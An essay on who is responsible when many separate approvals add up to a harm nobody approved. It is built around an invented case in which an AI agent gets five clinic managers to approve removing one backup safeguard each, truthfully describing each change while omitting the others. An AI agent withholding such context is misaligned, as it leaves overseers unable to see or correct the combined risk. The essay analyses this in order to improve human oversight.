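# Responsibility for outcomes that no single approval authorized

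## How a series of approvals can lead to a result nobody approved

When several people each approve a small part of a plan, the parts together can produce a harm that none of them approved. Political scientists and philosophers have asked for decades who is responsible for such harms, mostly in governments and companies. The same question now arises for AI systems that carry out long plans and stop to ask people for permission. The clinic records case, an invented example, shows how such a harm can happen.

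A clinic protects its patient records with five safeguards and can restore the records after a fault as long as any three remain. To reduce storage costs, the clinic approves a plan that sets the goal and leaves the means to an AI agent. Over two weeks, the agent asks each of five managers for permission to remove a different safeguard. In each request, it truthfully describes what that one change does but doesn't mention the other four. Every manager agrees, and the agent removes each safeguard as soon as it has permission. After the third removal, too few safeguards remain to restore the records, and the agent then removes the last two. When a fault later destroys the records, the clinic cannot restore them.

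Each manager gave an approval, meaning a recorded permission for one proposed change. Together, the five changes had a cumulative outcome, which was the loss of the records. Nobody lied, and nobody agreed to this outcome, which appeared in none of the requests.

### Agents, plans and approvals

An AI agent, in the working definition of Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, is a system that joins a large language model (the kind of AI that generates text) to ordinary software, so that it can call and run external tools. A plain chatbot can recommend deleting a backup, but an agent can delete it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, offer no definition of their own and set four requirements instead. A system must work with little human oversight. It must break a high-level goal into smaller ones, which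 in practice means making at least three tool calls unaided. It must be able to change its surroundings as well as converse, and it must cope with under-specified instructions. This last requirement matters most for the clinic. "Cut the storage costs" is an under-specified instruction, and the agent filled in the rest after the clinic had given its approval. (Staufer and colleagues use words like "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing human intentions to the software, and nothing in the clinic case needs more than that.)

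Approving a plan is therefore different from executing it. The approver permits what the plan describes, while whoever executes it makes the particular changes and settles whatever the plan left open. Drexler, at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, bases a proposal for organizing advanced AI on keeping such roles apart: some systems propose plans, independent evaluations help select among them, other systems carry out incremental actions, and separate monitoring guides revision of the plan. The clinic had a plan and carried it out in increments, but no one monitored how the increments added up.

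Existing products distinguish between approving a plan and approving each step. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a plan mode in which it reads files and writes a plan but normally cannot edit the user's source code until the user approves, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. The user can then send the plan back for more work, approve it and review every edit, or approve it and let a second AI model check the actions. The option to review every edit makes sense only if approving the plan does not also approve each edit.

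Approving an end does not mean approving every means to it, so the clinic's original decision did not cover everything the agent later did. The clinic agreed to store its patient records more cheaply, which presupposes that it would still have the records. Its position would be different if it had signed off on "any change that saves money, whatever the risk to the records", but few people knowingly sign such things.

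The five later approvals do not add up to the missing permission either. A manager who hears nothing about other changes will naturally assume that there are none, and that removing one of the five safeguards leaves four, one more than the clinic needs. This is correct for the first manager. The second manager is wrong but harmlessly so, since three safeguards remain, while the third manager's approval leaves only two. Each manager permitted one change on an assumption that was true only for the first, and none of them permitted all five changes together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) traces a related fault to approval prompts that show only the next step. It uses the term "cumulative authorization failure" for cases where a step that is permitted by itself completes a result the user had forbidden.

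The usual safeguard on commercial agents has been to ask the user to approve each step. Of the five agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026, four relied on frequent user prompts at least some of the time. Automated checks are now replacing this practice. In August 2026, Anthropic made such a check the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change and reports that users approved 97% of prompts about single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. This gap alone does not prove that users were careless, since most prompts concern safe, routine commands.

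Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session. One prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Unlike those commands, the clinic's requests would look harmless even to a manager who read every word. Neither closer attention to each request nor a better automated check would have saved the records unless someone or something also took the earlier removals into account.

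### What it means to be responsible

Suppose the patients now demand to know who is responsible. They may be asking several things. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) lists nine meanings of "responsibility", and five of them matter for the clinic.

Sometimes calling something "responsible" only means that it was a cause, as when people say an earthquake was responsible for a hundred deaths. In the clinic, the third manager's approval reduced the safeguards below the number needed, so it is an obvious candidate for a cause. It is harder than it looks to determine whether the other approvals were causes too.

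A person who helped cause an outcome is to blame for it only if blame would be an appropriate response to what they did. The third manager did not know that two safeguards were already gone. Ignorance of that kind often excuses a person, though it excuses less if the manager ought to have asked.

Answerability, which van de Poel and colleagues call accountability, is the duty to explain and justify what happened. A person can owe an explanation even if they did nothing wrong. The head of the clinic may have to account for the loss without having seen any of the five requests. The explanation is owed to someone, in this case the patients first of all.

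Liability is the duty to repair damage or compensate for it, and in law it extends to punishment. The clinic might owe its patients money even if no manager deserves blame. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, holds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

Blame, answerability and liability are backward-looking because they concern something that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something does or does not happen. Someone with forward-looking responsibility for the safety of train passengers has that duty before the train leaves the station. The clinic had given nobody the duty to make sure that three safeguards remained.

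That omission matters for the backward-looking questions too, because blame often rests on an earlier duty. In an example from van de Poel and colleagues, a shipping company is to blame for a disaster at sea because it failed in its responsibility to provide qualified crew, good equipment and inspections. Investigators at the clinic would find that nobody had been assigned the equivalent job of keeping count of the safeguards. They could still ask whether each manager had a more general duty to find out what else was changing, but that is a weaker and more disputable basis for blame than failure to do an assigned job.

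### The problem of many hands

The clinic's difficulty is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute in many different ways to a modern state's decisions and policies, it is difficult to say that any one of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought that the two usual solutions both distort the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical one places responsibility with whoever is at the top, and the collective one places it with the whole group. He preferred to ask of each individual whether that person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

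Van de Poel and colleagues define the problem of many hands more narrowly. In their definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of their book, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any of the individuals responsible for it. They then work out a version of the problem for each normative sense of responsibility, so a single event may pose the problem in one sense and not in another. If every manager has a good excuse, the clinic case may be a problem of many hands with respect to blame, but it is not one with respect to answerability if a manager has to explain the losses to the patients.

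Van de Poel and colleagues explain that a group could be responsible for a harm when none of its members is, because a harm that no individual could reasonably have foreseen may be foreseeable from what all of them knew together. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, an article on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, quotes their explanation. The clinic fits it closely. Each manager knew of only one removal. If the five had compared notes, they would have counted five removals, and anyone who knew the rule about three safeguards would have seen the danger.

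It is debatable whether five people who never met to discuss the subject form the right kind of group. The case that they do is stronger because they all work for one clinic, an organized body with its own aims. Van de Poel and colleagues also allow for looser collections of people who share no aim but whom one could reasonably expect to organize themselves to prevent a harm. If the five approvers had worked for separate firms, the case for collective responsibility would have to rest on that expectation, which is a weaker basis.

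Thompson's definition describes a difficulty in finding who is responsible, so there may still be somebody to find. An investigator who discovered that the third manager had heard about the first two removals would have made some progress. On the narrower definition, no such investigation can succeed, because only the group is responsible and none of the individuals is. (Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use the term "responsibility void" when an outcome of several people's acts leaves none of them individually responsible, whether or not the group is.) Thompson's is the better definition to begin with, because an inquiry that starts from the narrower one assumes that no individual manager is responsible, which it needs to establish.

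Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that people accept the familiar excuses too readily and that the search for responsible individuals can go much further than it usually does. He expects that inquiries will often find someone, but he also thinks that in a large disaster the individuals' faults, even added together, can seem small compared with the damage. For example, a manager who should have asked one more question has committed only a minor wrong, even when all of a clinic's patients have lost their medical records.

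Thompson responds by adding a forward-looking task to the backward-looking one. After a failure, an inquiry should separate individuals' errors from defects in the way the organization works. It should then name particular people or bodies as overseers, who must watch for such defects and correct them or recommend corrections. If the overseers neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to blame next time, however many people contribute to the harm. Thompson thinks the backward-looking task is still necessary. He criticizes the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it set out to learn lessons while declining to blame individuals. In his view, an analysis that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for later officials.

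The clinic faces both tasks. Judging after the harm means establishing which of the five approvals contributed to the loss and whether any manager is to blame. Assigning ownership before a harm means choosing an outcome owner, a person or body named in advance as answerable for the cumulative outcome of a plan. Thompson's overseers watch over an organization's structure, often for years, whereas an outcome owner may be answerable for a single plan that an agent completes in two weeks. The clinic would have had to name its owner before the agent sent the first request, or at the latest before the third manager replied.

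## Finding which approvals contributed to the harm

The third manager's approval looks like the cause of the loss, but it may not be. Lawyers and philosophers have developed tests for whether an act caused an outcome, and the two best-known tests give opposite results for the clinic.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the third manager had refused and the other four had still approved, the agent would have removed four safeguards and left one. The clinic needs three to restore the records, so it still could not have restored them. The same is true for each of the other managers, so by this test none of the five approvals caused the loss.

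Two other things do pass the test. Without the fault, the clinic would still have its records, and without the original plan, the agent would not have asked anyone for permission. An investigator who relied on the but-for test alone would report that a technical fault and a cost-cutting plan destroyed the records and that the five approvals had nothing to do with it. Yet the records would have survived if all five managers had refused. (Three refusals would have been enough.)

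The but-for test fails here because there were more approvals than the harm required, which philosophers call overdetermination. If only three managers had approved, each approval would have passed the test. With two more, none passes, so no manager counts as having contributed. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, the legal scholar Richard Wright (2021) discusses the failure of the but-for test as an exclusive test of causation. An act that passes is very probably a cause, but one that fails may be too.

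### The NESS test

The main alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated it in 1959, and Wright later worked it out in much more detail. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm but would not have been sufficient without that act. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, illustrate the test with three walkers who lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger. Any two could have lifted it, so no single walker was needed. But each was a necessary member of a pair that could have lifted the tree, so all three helped to cause the rescue.

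The clinic case has the same structure. Any three of the approvals, together with the fault, were enough to lose the records, because the agent acted on every approval. Each approval was necessary to its set, because two removals would have left three safeguards, from which the clinic could have restored everything. Each manager's approval belongs to six of the ten possible sets of three, and belonging to one is enough to make it a cause. All five approvals are therefore causes, and so is the fault.

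This test is a much better answer and has wide support. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, wrote that most scholars regarded Wright's version as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright reports that academics now generally accept the test, as do a growing number of the courts that know about it, though he is its leading advocate and therefore not a neutral source.

Its weak point is the word "sufficient", which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, complains that nobody has properly defined. In one of his examples, a woman drinks poisoned tea and dies. The poison and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, but only if she had no natural immunity and nobody gave her an antidote, and it is unclear where the list of such conditions should stop. At the clinic, three missing safeguards and a fault were sufficient only if nobody happened to have a spare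 copy of the records on a laptop. Halpern's remedy is to write out a model that lists the events under consideration and the rules connecting them. A model of the clinic could have one entry for each approval, one for the fault, and a rule that the clinic loses the records if there is a fault and at least three approvals. People can still argue about whether the model describes the clinic correctly, but they no longer have to argue about what "sufficient" means.

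Who counts as a cause can depend on the choice of model. Halpern discusses Wright's case in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The smaller discharge is a cause if the first defendant could have released less, say 4 units, but not if the first defendant could only release all 15 or none. Suppose the clinic's agent had put three removals into one request and sent the other two to a second manager. If the first manager had to accept or reject all three together, the second manager's approval was not a cause of the loss, because the first approval was sufficient alone and could not have been smaller. If the first manager could have ticked the three items separately, the second approval was a cause. The layout of an approval prompt can therefore affect whether another person's approval contributed to a harm.

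### Whether the third approval was special

All five approvals pass the NESS test, but the third differed from the others in its effect on only one of two events that are easy to confuse. The clinic first lost the ability to restore its records and later lost the records themselves.

The clinic lost the ability to restore its records when the agent removed the third safeguard. The first three approvals caused this loss, and the fourth and fifth came too late to contribute. Although the third approval was the last of the three, it was no more necessary than the first or second.

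The records disappeared only when the fault struck. All five safeguards were gone by then, and the order in which they went made no difference to the clinic's position. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, makes the same point with a butcher who orders another 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Whether a buyer could have prevented an order depends on the total sold that day, not on the buyer's place in the queue. If the butcher sells 67, the buyer of the fiftieth chicken sets off the second order, but if that buyer had stayed away, the next one would have set it off instead. If he sells exactly 50, any of the 50 buyers could have prevented the second order by staying away.

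The fourth and fifth approvals made an unsafe position harder to repair. The clinic could still have recovered, but it needed to put back one safeguard after the third removal and three after the fifth. One might object that the first three removals had already done all the damage. The last two approvals would then be like the poison in a variation on Halpern's story of the poisoned tea, in which someone shoots the woman dead before the poison takes effect. But the woman was already dead when the poison would have killed her, whereas the clinic still had all its records when the agent made the fourth and fifth removals.

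Which approvals were causes therefore depends on when the fault happened. If it had happened between the third and fourth removals, the first three approvals would have been causes even by the but-for test, and the last two would not have been causes at all.

The test also has to be applied to what people did and not to what they were prepared to do. Braham and van Hees describe an assassin who will shoot only if a colleague has not already poisoned the victim. The colleague uses the poison, and the assassin never fires. A careless use of the NESS test would count the assassin's plan as a cause of the death, so they recommend working through such cases move by move. In the same way, a sixth manager who would have approved if a colleague had refused did not cause the loss of the records. (Whether that manager's willingness excuses the colleague is a question about blame.)

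### Measuring how much depended on each approval

Both tests give only a yes or no. Yet many people would feel that a manager's approval counts for more when three managers approve than when five do. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure this difference.

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a degree of responsibility for each act that was a cause of an outcome. The degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before reversing the act would reverse the outcome. An act that was not a cause scores 0. In an election that ends 11–0, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before any one winning vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive and scores 1.

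At the clinic, the first manager's approval would have been decisive if exactly two of the other managers had approved. In fact all four did. Two of them would have had to refuse, so k is 2 and the approval scores 1/3. The calculation is the same for the other managers, and the five scores sum to 5/3. With fewer approvals, both the individual scores and their sum would have been higher:

| Managers who approve | Other refusals that would make one approval decisive (k) | Score of each approval | Sum of the scores |
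|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The reciprocal of a manager's score is the number of refusals, including the manager's own, that it would have taken to save the records. A score of 1/3 means three refusals. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a system in which every part has a low score does not depend on any one part. At the clinic, low scores are bad news because they mean that no single refusal could have prevented the harm.

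The exact fraction is less reliable than the ranking. Halpern himself calls the definition naive and considers others. One, 1/2^k, would give each manager 1/4, for a total of 5/4. Another counts how many different changes would make an act decisive. He cites experiments suggesting that people judge responsibility roughly as the original definition does, and later work suggesting that they also consider the number of such changes. An investigator can safely report that each approval was less decisive than it would have been among only three, but it would be rash to report that each manager was "one-third responsible".

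### Whether the shares must sum to one

Responsibility for an outcome can total 5/3 if one person's larger share does not leave less for the others. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman defended this view in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985). On this view, how responsible people are depends on what they did and knew and on how their acts are connected to the outcome, not on how responsible anyone else is. Alex Kaiserman, who agrees with Zimmerman on the main point, calls the mistake of treating responsibility as something to be divided up the "pie fallacy".

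In Kaiserman's clearest example, two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Each assassin seems fully responsible, just as one who had acted alone would be, so their combined responsibility would be twice that of a lone assassin.

Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about the case where it takes both bullets to kill the victim. Zimmerman holds that each assassin is still as responsible as a lone killer, while Kaiserman holds that each is somewhat less responsible, because neither shot was enough and each merely contributed to a single killing. Chockler and Halpern's measure reverses Kaiserman's result. Each shot scores 1 when both bullets are needed, because either assassin could have saved the victim by holding fire, but only 1/2 when one bullet would be enough. Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of committing the pie fallacy themselves,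 because their measure lowers one person's score merely when another person joins in.

The accusation is half right. Chockler and Halpern's scores do not divide a fixed total, as the table shows, but the first manager's score falls from 1 to 1/3 when the fourth and fifth managers approve, although nothing the first manager did or knew has changed. If the score measured moral responsibility, managers could reduce their own by persuading colleagues to approve as well, which is absurd. The score is much easier to defend as a measure of how far the outcome depended on one person's decision. Chockler and Halpern claim little more than that, since they say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to morality.

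Shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%, so an inquiry that gives each of the five managers 20% of the responsibility has assumed something it should have argued for. The managers also don't become less responsible if the head of the clinic announces that she takes full responsibility.

Compensation, by contrast, has a fixed total. If the patients are owed $100,000, somebody must decide how much of it each party pays. Wright treats this as a question of liability, separate from the question of what caused the harm. Much of the appeal of dividing responsibility like a pie may come from thinking of it as compensation.

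### Contributions too small to notice

We can count refusals at the clinic because there is a sharp line between three safeguards and two. Other plans do their damage gradually. Suppose the agent had saved space by compressing the clinic's X-ray images a little more with each of a thousand approvals. No doctor can tell any version from the one before it, but by the end the images are useless. Every approver can say, seemingly correctly, that their approval made no difference.

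Derek Parfit examined such reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is to credit each person with an equal share of the total. Kagan repeats the kind of example Parfit used against it, in which five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. On the equal-shares view, each has saved five people, so the fifth rescuer would be right to stay with the group even if leaving would save someone else's life. Staying would let that person die without saving anyone extra. Parfit thought it was also a mistake to ignore effects because nobody can perceive them, or to look only at the effects of a single act. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On that view, the thousand approvers of the X-ray compression cannot excuse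 themselves by pointing out how little each of them did.

Kagan wants to show that one can criticize such acts without appealing to sets of acts or to harms that nobody notices. He first argues that in cases with a trigger, such as the butcher's, a small chance of causing a large harm is reason enough not to act. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order of 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is raised and killed.

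Kagan then argues that every case of this sort has a trigger. Parfit had imagined a torture victim whose many tormentors each increase the current by an amount too small to feel. Kagan gives the machine a thousand switches and supposes that someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. The victim says no when all the switches are off and yes when all are on, so his answer must change at some setting. Kagan concludes that one more switch makes a difference to how the victim feels at that point, though the difference might be so slight that he would notice it only by comparing both settings with a third. If this is right, some approval in the X-ray case must also have changed what a doctor could see.

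Kagan's example resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn the heap into something else, although removing enough of them does. In a 2011 reply, Julia Nefsky argues that Kagan dismisses such cases too quickly and has not shown that some step must make things worse. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that she has found serious gaps in Kagan's argument but thinks his conclusion may survive them, because the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a more skeptical article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, allows that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter about whether a small contribution played any causal role.

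The clinic's investigators do not need to settle this dispute, because the rule about three safeguards sets a sharp threshold and Kagan's first argument applies, with one correction. A manager's approval is decisive only if exactly two of the other four managers approve. The chance of that would be 1 in 5 if every number of other approvals from zero to four were equally likely. But it would be only about 1 in 200 if each colleague independently approved 97% of requests, as Claude Code's users did with prompts about single actions. This reason for any one manager to refuse therefore weakens as the others' approval becomes more automatic.

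Kagan accepts the further consequence that someone who knows for certain that their act will change nothing has no reason of this kind to refrain from it. If the fifth manager had known that four safeguards were already gone, she could have said, correctly, that refusing was pointless. But she could also have raised the alarm, and the clinic could then have put the safeguards back before the fault.

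Parfit's approach suits the X-ray case better. Even if Kagan is right that one approval was decisive, an inquiry is unlikely to find it. The inquiry would do better to treat the thousand approvals as a set and record how much each one reduced the quality of the images.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to whether it happens, as long as its contribution is not superfluous. If the same holds for harm, each step in the compression can contribute to the ruin of the images even though no step is decisive. Her distinction is also the best argument for judging the fourth and fifth managers less harshly. The first three approvals each brought the clinic closer to being unable to restore its records, and the last two could not bring it any closer. But the last two also made the clinic's position harder to repair.

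### The records an investigator needs

To run any of these tests, the investigator needs both a list of who approved what and the rule that the clinic could manage with any three safeguards. Without the rule, the investigator can't tell which sets of approvals were sufficient or how many refusals would have saved the records.

Investigators also need a dated record of what the agent did with each permission, because an approval the agent never acted on did not cause anything. Comparing the dates when safeguards were removed with the date of the fault shows which ones were missing at the time. If the damage was gradual, investigators instead need measurements from before and after each change, and an untouched original for comparison.

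The effect of refusing a request is harder to document when the manager approved it. All the calculations above assume that a refusal would have left one safeguard in place and changed nothing else, but the agent might have made the same request to another manager or found another way to disable the safeguard. Its instructions and its responses to earlier refusals are the best evidence of what it would have done. The investigator should also keep each prompt exactly as the manager saw it, including the buttons, to show whether the manager could have approved only part of the request.

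The prompts also help show what each manager knew, which is essential to judging blame but plays no part in the causal tests. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A manager who was sure that nobody else was removing safeguards would have a degree of blame of 0, whatever the results of the causal tests. The calculation can instead use what the manager ought to have believed, which may give a very different answer. Either version requires evidence of what was on the screen and what colleagues had told one another. Halpern warns that companies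 and defendants often delete emails to hide what they knew and when, so the clinic should keep these records where the approvers cannot alter them.

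## Deciding which approvers are to blame

All five managers helped to cause the loss of the records, but that alone does not mean any of them is to blame. Thompson sets two tests of individual responsibility, and a person must meet both. The causal criterion is that the person helped to cause the outcome, and the volitional criterion is that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Philosophers usually treat knowledge and control as separate conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains.

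A manager either meets the causal criterion or doesn't, but can meet the volitional one to different degrees, since people can be more or less ignorant and under more or less pressure. Most differences in blame among the managers will therefore come from what they knew and what else they could have done.

Passing the causal threshold does not make someone the main cause either. Thompson notes that people often single out one cause from many based on what they expected of each person. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig and still count as one of its most important causes, because he neglected his duty. If the second manager had been in charge of backups, people would single out her approval for the same reason, although it was no more necessary than the other four.

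Thompson takes the excuses that officials offer and asks when each one removes or reduces responsibility. The managers could offer four of them.

### "Someone else would have approved it"

Approvers in organizations can often say truthfully that someone else would have approved the request, because one person can usually replace another. If a manager had refused, the agent could have sent the same request to her deputy. Thompson objects that if this excuse clears one person, it clears everybody. The manager can point to the deputy who would have been responsible in her place, the deputy could have pointed to the next person in line, and so on until nobody is left.

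The argument is incomplete, because perhaps nobody is responsible. But it does show that the excuse implies far more than the person offering it intends. Thompson therefore relaxes the but-for test for overdetermined outcomes, which the NESS test also handles.

The excuse has some force in one situation. Björnsson (2021), in *Being implicated*, describes a dealer who sells a woman a dangerous drug. The drug triggers a psychosis, and she drives off a cliff and dies. In one version, she would otherwise have bought the drug from other dealers. In another, she had a legitimate prescription and was on her way to a pharmacy. The dealer acts equally badly in both, but Björnsson thinks it fitting to be indignant with him over her death only in the first, because only in that version did her death require someone to disregard her safety.

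A manager who approved carelessly is no less to blame if a colleague in her place would also have approved carelessly. She has a better defense if the colleague would have approved blamelessly. She is then still to blame for her carelessness, but less clearly for the loss.

### The avoidance condition

Braham and van Hees also reject the excuse in most cases, without needing to assume that somebody must be responsible. They set three conditions for responsibility: the person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong, the person's conduct must have been a cause of the outcome by the NESS test, and the person must have had a reasonable alternative that would have lowered their chance of contributing to the outcome. They call the third the avoidance condition.

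Responsibility depends on the chance of contributing to the harm, which can differ greatly from the chance that the harm happens. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two snipers shoot the same victim, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but he is responsible for the death because he could have avoided being one of the killers by holding his fire.

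Their formal version gives each option an "avoidance potential", the number of feasible combinations of other people's choices in which a person who takes that option does not help to cause the harm. A person is responsible if their act was a cause of the harm and some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. Their later paper uses probabilities instead of a count, which makes the measure easier to apply to the clinic.

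Suppose one manager knows that the agent has requests pending with all four of her colleagues, and that each colleague has a 97% chance of approving. If she approves and a fault occurs, her approval will be a cause of the loss as long as at least two of the others also approve, which is about 99.99% likely. If she refuses, no approval of hers can contribute to the loss. Kagan's argument gives her little reason to refuse, because refusing has only about a 1 in 200 chance of saving the records. Under the avoidance condition, she is responsible if she approves, provided that it was reasonable to ask her to refuse.

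Suppose a manager justifiably believed that hers was the only change. As far as she could tell, four safeguards would remain, so neither approving nor refusing could contribute to a loss, and neither option was safer. Braham and van Hees do not hold people responsible when a false but justified belief leads them to assign zero probability to the dangerous possibilities. She is therefore not to blame for the loss, although her approval helped to cause it.

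The calculation for the manager who knew assumes that she could only approve or refuse. If she could also have warned her colleagues, and a warning would have stopped the removals, then refusing quietly was not enough to avoid blame. Braham and van Hees count omissions as possible causes, so her silence would have contributed to the loss. The result therefore depends on whose omissions the investigators consider. When a plant dies because someone forgot a promise to water it, we count that person's omission but not the Queen of England's, although she did not water it either. Braham and van Hees accept that we exclude her because of prior expectations about who should have acted, and that investigators must justify such choices.

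If all her colleagues were innocent, Björnsson might be more lenient toward the manager who knew. In one of his cases, a normally reliable source tells a large group of people that a paint solvent is harmless, and they pour enough of it into a lake to kill the fish many times over. Adam, who knows that it is toxic, adds a little more. Björnsson thinks it is fitting to be indignant at Adam's recklessness, but not to be indignant with him over the dead fish. The avoidance condition would make him responsible for the dead fish as well. This disagreement matters less at the clinic, because the manager could do more than abstain. Björnsson agrees that someone is to blame for a harm if they could easily have prevented it but did not care enough to do so.

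### "I did not know about the other changes"

The second manager's defense depends on whether the ignorance was justified. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it was deliberate or negligent. A manager who suspected that other safeguards were being removed, and avoided checking so she could later deny knowing, has no excuse, but negligence is harder to judge.

Goodrich's *In Defense of Moderation* (2023) describes Anne, a lifeguard who performs standard CPR on an infant. The infant dies but would have survived a different procedure, which Anne did not know because she had left her training early to smoke, knowing she might miss something important. Anne did what she thought was right at the pool, and her fault lies in her earlier decision to leave training. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this "tracing" responsibility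 back to a time when the person met the conditions for it.

A manager who skipped the meeting about the three-safeguard rule would be in Anne's position. Most approvers never make such a decision. They read a request without thinking to ask what else is changing. If culpable ignorance always had to begin with a knowing lapse, they would all have an excuse. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that a prominent version of the tracing view relies on too narrow an idea of control, and he offers an account based on people's capacities instead. That kind of account suits the clinic better because it lets investigators ask whether a manager could have noticed the gap in the request, even if she never decided to ignore it.

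How much should the manager have asked? The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) points out that a duty to question all one's beliefs is poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. Thompson offers a more definite standard, which depends partly on how much is at stake and does not require an official to have foreseen the particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. An executive should know that strong incentives to finish quickly make people more likely to compromise on safety, even if he could not have predicted which procedures a drilling team would neglect. Similarly, the manager need not have guessed which colleagues the agent would approach, but she should have known that a plan to save storage might lead to more than one deletion.

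Before approving the removal of a safeguard, then, an approver ought to find out:

- what the safeguard protects and how many others must remain
- what the same plan has already removed
- which other removals are pending or planned

The last item matters most for the first manager, because nothing had gone yet when she approved. A request to change a menu's color needs none of this.

A manager who failed to ask is to blame for the loss only if asking would have revealed the danger. If the clinic kept no record of the changes and the agent would have given a misleading answer, she was careless, but she would not have learned of the danger by asking. She has a weaker defense if she says that her colleagues didn't ask either. Björnsson imagines three passersby who each ignore the cries of a man trapped under a beam that takes two people to lift. No passerby could have saved him alone, yet Björnsson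 thinks it fitting to be indignant with each of them over his death, because he died through the indifference of all three.

A manager who approved a routine-looking request on a busy day, when she should have asked one more question, is neither blameless nor willfully blind. Her ignorance reduces her blame but does not remove it.

### Requests from agents and from colleagues

An approver has the same duty to inquire about an AI agent's request as about a colleague's, but she has less reason to be reassured by an agent's silence. A colleague who knew that two safeguards had already been removed would normally mention it, so a colleague's request without a warning is some evidence that other safeguards are still in place. An agent's accurate description of one change is no evidence about other changes unless the clinic has set up the agent to report them and checked that it does.

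A colleague who split one dangerous change into five harmless-looking requests would also be an obvious person to blame, but if an agent split it, there may be no such person. Braham and van Hees's first condition requires an ability to tell right from wrong, and investigators probably could not apply it to the clinic's agent as they would to a manager. The approvers cannot assume that whoever assembled the requests has taken responsibility for their combined effect.

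An agent makes the duty easier to meet in one respect. A manager can ask it for a list of every change under the plan and get an answer in seconds, without offending anyone, so lack of time becomes a poor excuse for not asking. She should still compare the answer with a separate record, since the agent may leave something out.

But agents can also send far more requests than colleagues do. Nobody can investigate hundreds of requests a week, so an approver who misses the dangerous one among them deserves less blame than one who had a single request to consider. More of the blame belongs to whoever decided she should receive so many. An organization can reasonably expect approvers to inquire carefully about a few important changes, and it should arrange its requests so that approvers can recognize those changes.

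### "I had no real choice"

Thompson takes officials who offer this excuse to mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. They rarely mean that someone forced them to act. Aristotle's sea captain must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but he still makes a decision. We can judge his decision if we specify which alternatives were realistically available.

A person is fully excused if every alternative was too much to expect of them. Braham and van Hees do not blame a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking her life. Their formal theory assumes a standard for reasonable alternatives but does not specify it, so investigators must supply their own. They could start by comparing what the person would have lost with what was at stake for others. Braham and van Hees contrast someone who drives a gas-guzzling car for fun with someone who drives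 it the same distance to take his wife, who is in labor, to the hospital.

Suppose the clinic's servers were almost full, and if the manager had refused, doctors could not have saved new test results that afternoon. She would deserve less blame for approving, because both options were bad. If instead she approved because the director had told everyone to cut costs and she did not want to seem obstructive, that pressure would hardly excuse her.

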